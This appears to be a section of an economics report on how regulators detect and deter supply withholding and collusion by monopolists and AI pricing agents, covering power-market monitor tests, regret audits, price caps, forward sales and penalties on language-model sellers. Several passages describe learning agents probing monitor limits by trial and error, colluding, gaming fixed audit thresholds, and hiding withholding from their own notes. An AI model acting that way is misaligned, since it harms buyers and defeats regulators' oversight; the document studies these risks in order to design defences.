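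A regulator can pay a private monopolist to produce more. If the payment equals consumer surplus, the owner's income becomes total surplus, and a profit-maximizing agent that counts the payment will make 80 units. To set the payment, the regulator has to know the demand curve but not the seller's cost. The payment comes to 3,200, and the regulator could deduct a fixed fee of up to 1,600 without leaving the owner worse off than an unregulated monopolist. But without knowing the cost, it can't tell how large a fee the owner would accept. David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed this kind of problem in 1982. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) studies a regulator that also doesn't know the cost, but can't use payments and can only restrict which prices the monopolist may charge.

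## Monitoring and market rules

An owner can undo a generous objective by rewriting the agent's reward or giving it false cost data, so regulators also need remedies that don't depend on the owner's goodwill. They can look for withheld supply and correct it, or they can change the market so that withholding is no longer profitable. Both approaches are most developed in electricity markets.

### How monitors test offers of electricity

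Under the market rules of ISO New England (2025), which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, software applies several tests before setting the real-time price. The pivotal supplier test calculates the supply margin by subtracting demand and required reserves from all the power on offer. A company that offers more than this margin is pivotal. In the earlier example with four plants, sellers offer 140 MWh and customers need 90 MWh, so the margin is 50 MWh. Company X is pivotal because it offers 70 MWh.

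The software then compares a pivotal company's offers with each plant's reference level, the monitor's estimate of the plant's offer in a competitive market. An offer fails this conduct test if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300 per cent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. The software then calculates the market price with the failed offer and again with the reference level in its place. If the offer raises the price by more than 200 per cent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower, the operator replaces the offer with the reference level.

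Company X's gas plant costs 40 to run, so under these rules the company could offer its power at up to 140. The offer of 89, which more than triples Company X's profit, passes. Behind a congested power line, the limits in both tests fall to 50 per cent or $25, whichever is lower. Company X could then offer the power at no more than 60, and the operator would cut an offer of 89 to 40.

A learning agent could find these limits by trial and error. If the oil plant were closed, the operator would cut an offer of 300 to 40 each time but would not change an offer of 140, so the agent would learn to offer 140.

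ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report*, written by the operator's internal monitor, found at least one pivotal supplier in about a third of real-time intervals in 2025. Pivotal companies' plants ran for more than 60,000 plant-hours each year under the looser offer limits, but the operator replaced offers under those limits in only 206 plant-hours over five years.

So few interventions could mean either that companies are competing or that the limits are too generous. The monitor's other figures suggest that companies are competing. It simulated the day-ahead market with every generator's offer set to its estimated cost, and found that the actual offers had raised prices by only 2.7 per cent. It also estimated that owners priced 1.3 per cent of capacity out of the real-time market, and this share didn't rise when spare supply was short. Even so, the monitor recommends reviewing the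 limits.

New England also has an external monitor. Its *2025 State of the Market Report* checks whether missing output grows with demand and company size over many hours, because withholding is most profitable for a large company when demand is high. The report counts unproduced output that would clearly have been profitable at the market price, as well as short outages and temporary cuts in capacity. Long outages are a less likely method of withholding, because the owner would also lose sales in hours when it couldn't influence the price.

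In 2025, plants left especially little profitable output unproduced in the hours of highest demand, and the three largest companies generally left less unproduced than the others. Comparing unproduced output with demand is a good way to check for withholding by learning agents, since an agent that had learned to withhold would do so mostly when it was profitable. But heat waves both raise demand and break machinery, so some genuine breakdowns can also look like withholding.

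Monitors can easily miss small reductions in supply. New England's monitor normally looks into a plant when its owner holds back more than 10 per cent of its capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower. In Li and Tesfatsion's simulation, the pivotal company raised its earnings by two thirds while hiding only 4.7 per cent of its capacity. ISO New England applies no minimum in congested areas, where a small reduction can matter most.

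All the price tests depend on a good estimate of cost. An owner whose fuel has become more expensive can ask for a higher reference level, but must supply evidence such as an invoice or a supplier's quote within five business days. A battery's opportunity cost is harder to document because there is no invoice for it.

### Auditing an algorithm for regret

Most markets have no monitor that knows every seller's costs. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that looking for secret deals between sellers doesn't work when programs reach high prices without them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing each seller's own sales data instead.

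Their audit measures a demanding kind of regret. Ordinary regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret considers each price separately. Suppose a hotel charges 100 on weekdays and 60 at weekends. No single price might beat that pair, but the hotel might have earned more by charging 90 whenever it charged 100. If σ is any rule that swaps each price p for another price σ(p), then

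calibrated regret = the largest average value of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p] that any σ achieves.

The auditor needs prices to vary in order to estimate what other prices would have earned. In the original version, the program picks each price at random, and every possible price must have some chance of being picked. The seller records the price, the sales and the probabilities. If a price had a one in twenty chance of being picked, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times to correct for how rarely the program tries it.

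*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price. For untried prices, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. A seller that never prices below 60 may then fail the audit, because a slightly lower price might have won it far more customers. The seller must show that its regret is low.

The audit does not need to settle the dispute over whether learning agents really punish one another. In the running example, two sellers that make 20 units each fail the audit whether they hold back to avoid retaliation or because they have never discovered that they could earn more by expanding.

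An auditor who doesn't know the seller's cost can still run the test by passing the seller if any plausible cost would make its regret low, but this can let colluding sellers pass. If each unit cost 40, making 20 units would be the best response to a rival's 20, so the two colluding sellers, whose true cost is 20, pass if the auditor thinks it could be 40. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with Q-learners, where sellers with collusive prices failed when the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely but passed when the range of possible costs extended far above the true one. The method also needs a lot of data, so it suits online markets with frequent sales better than a mine that signs a few contracts a year.

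### Why a seller restricting alone passes

A monopolist that makes 40 units at a cost of 20 each earns 1,600, and no other quantity would have earned more. It therefore has no regret and passes the audit, even if the auditor knows its cost exactly. Hartline and colleagues intend this result, since one property they require of their test is that "optimizing is not collusion".

Under the audit's definition, prices are competitive if self-interested sellers would reach them without coordinating, and such prices can be far above cost. In one example, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and equilibrium prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. By colluding, they could charge about 0.60 and 0.66. The audit is designed to detect the first seller's increase from 0.50 to 0.60, but not the larger gap between its cost of 0.10 and its competitive price of 0.50.

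Applied to the running example, with the true cost of 20, the audit gives the following results.

| Sellers' output | Total output | Price | Regret per period | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller makes 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | Pass |
| One seller makes 80 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | Fail |
| Two sellers make 20 each | 40 | 60 | 100 each | Both fail |
| Two sellers make 26.7 each | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0 | Both pass |
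| One makes 40, the other 20 | 60 | 40 | 100 for the larger | Larger fails |
| Two sellers make 40 each | 80 | 20 | 400 each | Both fail |

If a regulator forces the two colluding sellers to make best responses, total output rises from 40 to 53.3. Buyers gain, but output is still below the competitive level of 80. The audit cannot raise output to that level, because both arrangements in the table that would supply 80 units fail it.

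The audit can even reduce supply. When one seller commits to 40 units and its rival settles on 20, buyers get 60. The larger seller would have to cut its output to pass, and total supply would then fall to 53.3. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who don't optimize may fail the audit, but argue that this matters little because companies use pricing algorithms to maximize profit. A regulator would still need to exempt public sellers, cooperatives and anyone else who deliberately supplies more than the most profitable amount.

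Remedies that remove the threat of punishment have the same limit. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) subtract a penalty from a learning agent's reward if it behaves differently after a rival defects. The less the two patterns of behaviour overlap, the larger the penalty. In the earlier punishment example, a seller makes 20 units normally and 30 after a rival defects, so the patterns don't overlap and the penalty is at its maximum. A seller that always makes 26.7 units receives no penalty because its output doesn't change.

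The penalty substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners, whether they set prices or quantities. It is zero at the Cournot equilibrium by design, and it would not restrain a monopolist, which has no rival to punish. It could also discourage harmless reactions, such as adjusting to a rival's expansion.

### What else an auditor could examine

Training records would show which reward the company used, which quantities the agent tried and what each one earned. If the agent earned 1,600 by selling 80 units and 2,500 by selling 50, and then stopped selling 80, it probably restricted supply because doing so raised the price. The reward might also reveal an arrangement like KeySpan's, in which the seller profits from a rival's output. But an agent that learned to save water for a dry week would leave a similar record of selling less and earning more. A neural network also doesn't store a readable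 list of what it expects each quantity to earn, and a company that buys a trained agent may never have seen its training records.

Because the sales data from a regret audit include sales at different prices, an auditor could also use them to estimate demand and work out how many more units the seller could have sold above cost. The auditor would need more than a rough idea of cost for this. If a seller charges 60 and the auditor can't rule out a unit cost of 60, the seller might be a price taker.

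An auditor could also put a copy of the agent in a simulated market where its sales don't affect the price. If the copy still holds back 30 of its 80 units, it may have some other reason, such as caution. But it may also have learned to withhold because that raised prices in training, and still be following a policy such as "with 80 units in stock, offer 50" without recalculating which quantity earns the most. To distinguish these cases, the auditor would have to retrain the agent with a fixed price and see whether it stops withholding. Even then, the result would show what the training method tends to produce, and the deployed agent might have learned to withhold for a different reason.

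Simulations can also miss the situations that matter. Hartline and colleagues note that a pricing program may take in far more combinations of data than anyone could test. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal to warn that a company can hide bad behaviour from a test.

Power market operators have the advantage of knowing the formula that turns offers into prices, so they can simulate the market instead of the agent. New England's monitor calculated the 2.7 per cent this way. But repricing the offers doesn't restore the capacity of a plant whose owner falsely reported a breakdown, so the monitor has to detect false reports separately.

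An auditor can use a language model's notes to decide what to test, but the notes are weak evidence of how the model behaves. If a company penalized its agent for writing about restricting supply, the agent might keep restricting supply without mentioning it in its notes.

### Capping the price

A price cap can make withholding unprofitable even if the regulator can't recognize it. Suppose the monopolist in the running example may charge no more than 36. Buyers would pay at least 36 per unit for any quantity up to 64, so the price stays at the cap over that range. Each unit sold adds 16 to profit, and holding one back no longer raises the price of the rest. To sell a 65th, the monopolist would have to cut the price of all of them to 35, which would reduce its revenue. It therefore sells 64 units, the same total as four Cournot competitors would.

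Any cap between 20 and 60 works the same way, with output equal to 100 minus the cap. A cap above 60 changes nothing, and with a cap below 20 the seller produces nothing. An agent can respond to the cap without a new objective once it has enough experience to learn that selling less no longer raises the price.

The cap also reduces the reward for investment. With a cap of 36, the monopolist earns 1,024 instead of 1,600, too little to recover the development cost of 1,200 in the earlier example. The cap would have to be at least 40 to cover that cost.

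A price cap is hard to set correctly when demand changes. Suppose demand rises one evening so that the price is 140 minus the quantity sold, but sellers can produce only 64 units. The true scarcity price is 76. With the cap still at 36, customers want 104 units, and 40 orders go unfilled. Someone who values a unit at 130 may miss out while someone who values it at 40 gets one. If an extra unit of capacity costs 30 per evening, on top of the running cost of 20, it is worth building at a price of 76 but not at 36, so the low cap would prolong the shortage.

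Real power plants can depend heavily on such evenings. The *2025 State of the Market Report* notes that Texas does not pay plants separately for keeping capacity available, so those that run mainly at peak times rely on rare price spikes. Solar power, batteries and cautious grid management have made the spikes less common, and in 2024 and 2025 a new gas plant in Texas would have earned much less than in other markets.

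Other regions pay for capacity separately, which makes a low cap on energy prices more tolerable but leads to disputes over the price of capacity. After prices jumped in a July 2024 capacity auction held by PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, regulators approved changes meant to lower them. The Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* warns that lower capacity prices might discourage companies from building new plants.

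### Limits on each plant's offer

In Kell and colleagues' simulation, a cap of about twice the average price stopped even the largest learner from raising prices. A single market-wide cap doesn't always work, because it has to cover the cost of the most expensive plant that customers need. In the four-plant example, the cap must be at least 90 or the oil plant will never run, so Company X can still offer its gas plant at 89. Limiting each plant's offer according to its own cost solves this problem.

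Yu, Liu and Price (2010) tested limits on offer prices with learning agents in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*. They modelled California's grid using hourly demand from May to October 2004. Q-learning agents ran 23 power plants and could offer power at up to 16 per cent above cost. If the operator needed more power from a plant because of a congested transmission line, a rule proposed for California capped the plant's offer at 10 per cent above cost.

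| Compared with offers at cost | No limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers paid | 9.7% more | 2% more |
| Cost of generating the power | About 1.5% more | About 0.5% more |
| Profit of the largest plant | 47.9% more | No gain |

*Averages over 15 runs of each version.*

The limits worked even though the agents kept learning under them. But the operator in the simulation knew every plant's exact cost, and the agents couldn't report false breakdowns. The ceiling of 16 per cent also kept the agents from behaving much worse without the limits, so the experiment can't show how well the rule would work against extreme offers.

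Yu and colleagues say that the limits broke up implicit collusion between two large plants, which together had 64 per cent of the capacity in their area. That interpretation is doubtful, because sellers of that size could profit from high offers without colluding, and the paper doesn't check whether either would have earned more by asking a lower price. The distinction matters little to buyers here, because the limits restrain high offers whatever the reason for them.

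### Selling in advance

A seller gains less from a high market price if it has already sold some of its output at a fixed price. Suppose the monopolist has sold f units ahead and makes Q units in total. Only the remaining Q − f earn the market price, so

profit = fixed income + (100 − Q) × (Q − f) − 20Q.

Making slightly more changes profit at a rate of 80 + f − 2Q, which reaches zero at

Q = (80 + f) / 2.

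With 40 units sold ahead, the monopolist makes 60, and with 80 sold ahead it makes the competitive 80.

| Rule | Output | Price | Profit | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Price cap of 40 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Price cap of 36 | 64 | 36 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 40 units sold ahead | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 60 units sold ahead | 70 | 30 | 700 | 50 |
| 80 units sold ahead | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

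*Buyers who sign in advance foresee the market price and pay the same.*

KeySpan signed a contract that had the opposite effect of a forward sale. It paid KeySpan more when the price rose, as if f were negative, and so rewarded lower output.

Forward sales don't require a price limit, which could be too low on an evening of high demand. But a monopolist wouldn't choose them, because they reduce its profit, so a regulator would have to require them. Competing sellers may choose them voluntarily. If one of two Cournot competitors sells 20 units ahead, it commits to making 40, its rival cuts its output to 20, and the first seller's profit rises from 711 to 800. When both sellers choose forward sales to maximize their own profit, each sells 16 ahead and makes 32, the same output as when both owners have their agents count only a fifth of cost.

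Forward contracts are a weaker remedy when they come up for renewal. The *2025 State of the Market Report* notes that a seller with large forward sales may still want to withhold, because today's market prices influence what buyers will pay in the next round of contracts. An agent might learn to withhold for this reason if its training gives enough weight to future income, but not if it is trained only on each day's income.

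A company that supplies households at fixed rates is in a similar position to a forward seller. Yu and colleagues gave five such companies their own plants, each able to cover half of its owner's peak demand. These companies bought more power than they sold, and their agents learned to offer the plants' output at close to cost. When a company that only generated power owned the same plant, the agent learned to ask a much higher price on days of high demand.

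### Duties to offer and false breakdowns

A duty to offer all available capacity rules out physical withholding but doesn't limit the price. An owner could comply and still withhold supply by pricing some units higher than anyone will pay, so the duty has to come with a cap on offer prices. Even with both rules, a company that is still planning its factory could restrict supply by building one that makes only 40 units.

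Like an output floor, the duty needs an exception for breakdowns, which encourages false reports. ISO New England lists falsely declaring a plant out of service as physical withholding, and its monitor may check whether an outage was genuine. However, a fault that lasted two hours may leave little evidence for an inspector examining a turbine.

If plants are charged for missing output, no one has to prove that a company lied about an outage. In the four-plant example, Company X gains 2,000 by reporting that its 30 MWh gas plant is broken. A charge of 67 for each missing MWh, whatever the reason, would remove the gain. New England does something similar during shortages, when plants that produce less than their share pay those that produce more.

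Honest owners whose plants break down also pay the charge, and the *2025 State of the Market Report* predicts that companies will ask more for their capacity to cover the risk. New England limits each plant's monthly and yearly losses. This protects owners, but an owner whose plant has reached the limit may have little left to lose. The charge applies only during shortages, so it wouldn't deter Company X on an ordinary day with spare capacity.

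### More sellers

High prices attract competitors, and a regulator can make entry easier. If a second seller with the same costs joins the monopolist, output rises from 40 to 53.3. But entry also uses resources. Suppose the new seller has to spend 500 per period on its own factory. It still enters, because it expects to earn 711. Buyers gain 622, but society's loss from restricted output falls by only 444. Subtracting the 500 spent on the factory leaves society 56 worse off.

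Power lines can bring competition to an area without new plants. Around Boston, a company was pivotal in only 0.3 per cent of hours in 2025, even though two large plants had closed the year before, because the area can now import so much power. The *2025 State of the Market Report* attributes this mostly to transmission upgrades. New England has spent more than $13 billion on transmission since 2002, mainly for reliability, and the report considers much of the existing network uneconomic.

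Divestiture, or making a company sell some of its plants, creates competitors out of existing capacity. Splitting the monopolist into four equal firms raises output to 64 if they don't collude and costs don't rise. The effect on prices also depends on how the regulator divides the plants. If Company X sells its gas plant to one buyer, that buyer has no reason to leave it idle, since it owns no nuclear plant that would benefit. But it can still ask 89, because customers need 20 MWh that only gas or oil can supply. If three owners each get 10 MWh of the gas capacity, any two can meet that need, so competition can push the price down towards 40.

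The new owners also have to make their decisions separately. If all three use an agent from the same vendor, and it sets their offers to maximize their combined profit, the sale does not increase competition. A regulator may therefore need to follow a divestiture with an audit that checks whether the owners are jointly restricting supply.

### Public penalties for language-model sellers

The *Institutional AI* experiment of January 2026 tested enforcement on agents that choose quantities. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the rules and penalties at the start of each run. A program that used no language model then checked for signs that the two firms were dividing up the market's two products. The signs were firms changing output in step, differences between them that stayed unusually small, and each product becoming concentrated in one firm.

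A first violation brought a warning. Later violations brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The final penalty was suspension, during which the firm produced nothing for a fixed number of rounds. Firms could also earn credits against their fines if the market became less divided.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Public penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
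| Average market-division score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with a severe score | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

*90 runs of each version.*

The penalties lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with only the written ban (3.60) than with no rules (2.93).

According to the paper, a penalty deters collusion if the chance of triggering it, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the gain from collusion. In the running example, two sellers each gain 89 per period by cutting their output to 20 apiece. A 35 per cent fine would cost each seller 280, so it deters them if they expect to pay it at least about a third of the time.

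The threat alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average, so the agents seem to have changed their behavior largely after being caught. Part of the fall in profit came from the fines, so the fall doesn't measure how much buyers gained.

The program measures violations against the Cournot equilibrium, as a regret audit does, so two firms that restrict output only as much as is in each firm's own interest get a perfect score. A regulator who wanted to penalize that restriction too would need a different benchmark, such as the output at which price equals cost, and would have to estimate demand and costs to find it.

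Firms can also game fixed thresholds, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. One condition for relief from penalties is that concentration falls to a set level, but in a market with two firms, one can still have about 77 per cent of a product's sales at that level. The program could also fine firms for specializing in what they make most cheaply, even though such specialization can save resources.

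Suspending a seller can hurt the buyers it is meant to protect. If a regulator suspended one of the two Cournot sellers in the running example, the other would expand from 26.7 units to 40, and total output would fall from 53.3 to 40 until the suspended seller returned. The program used suspension only 12 times and relied mostly on fines, which penalize the firm while keeping its goods on the market.
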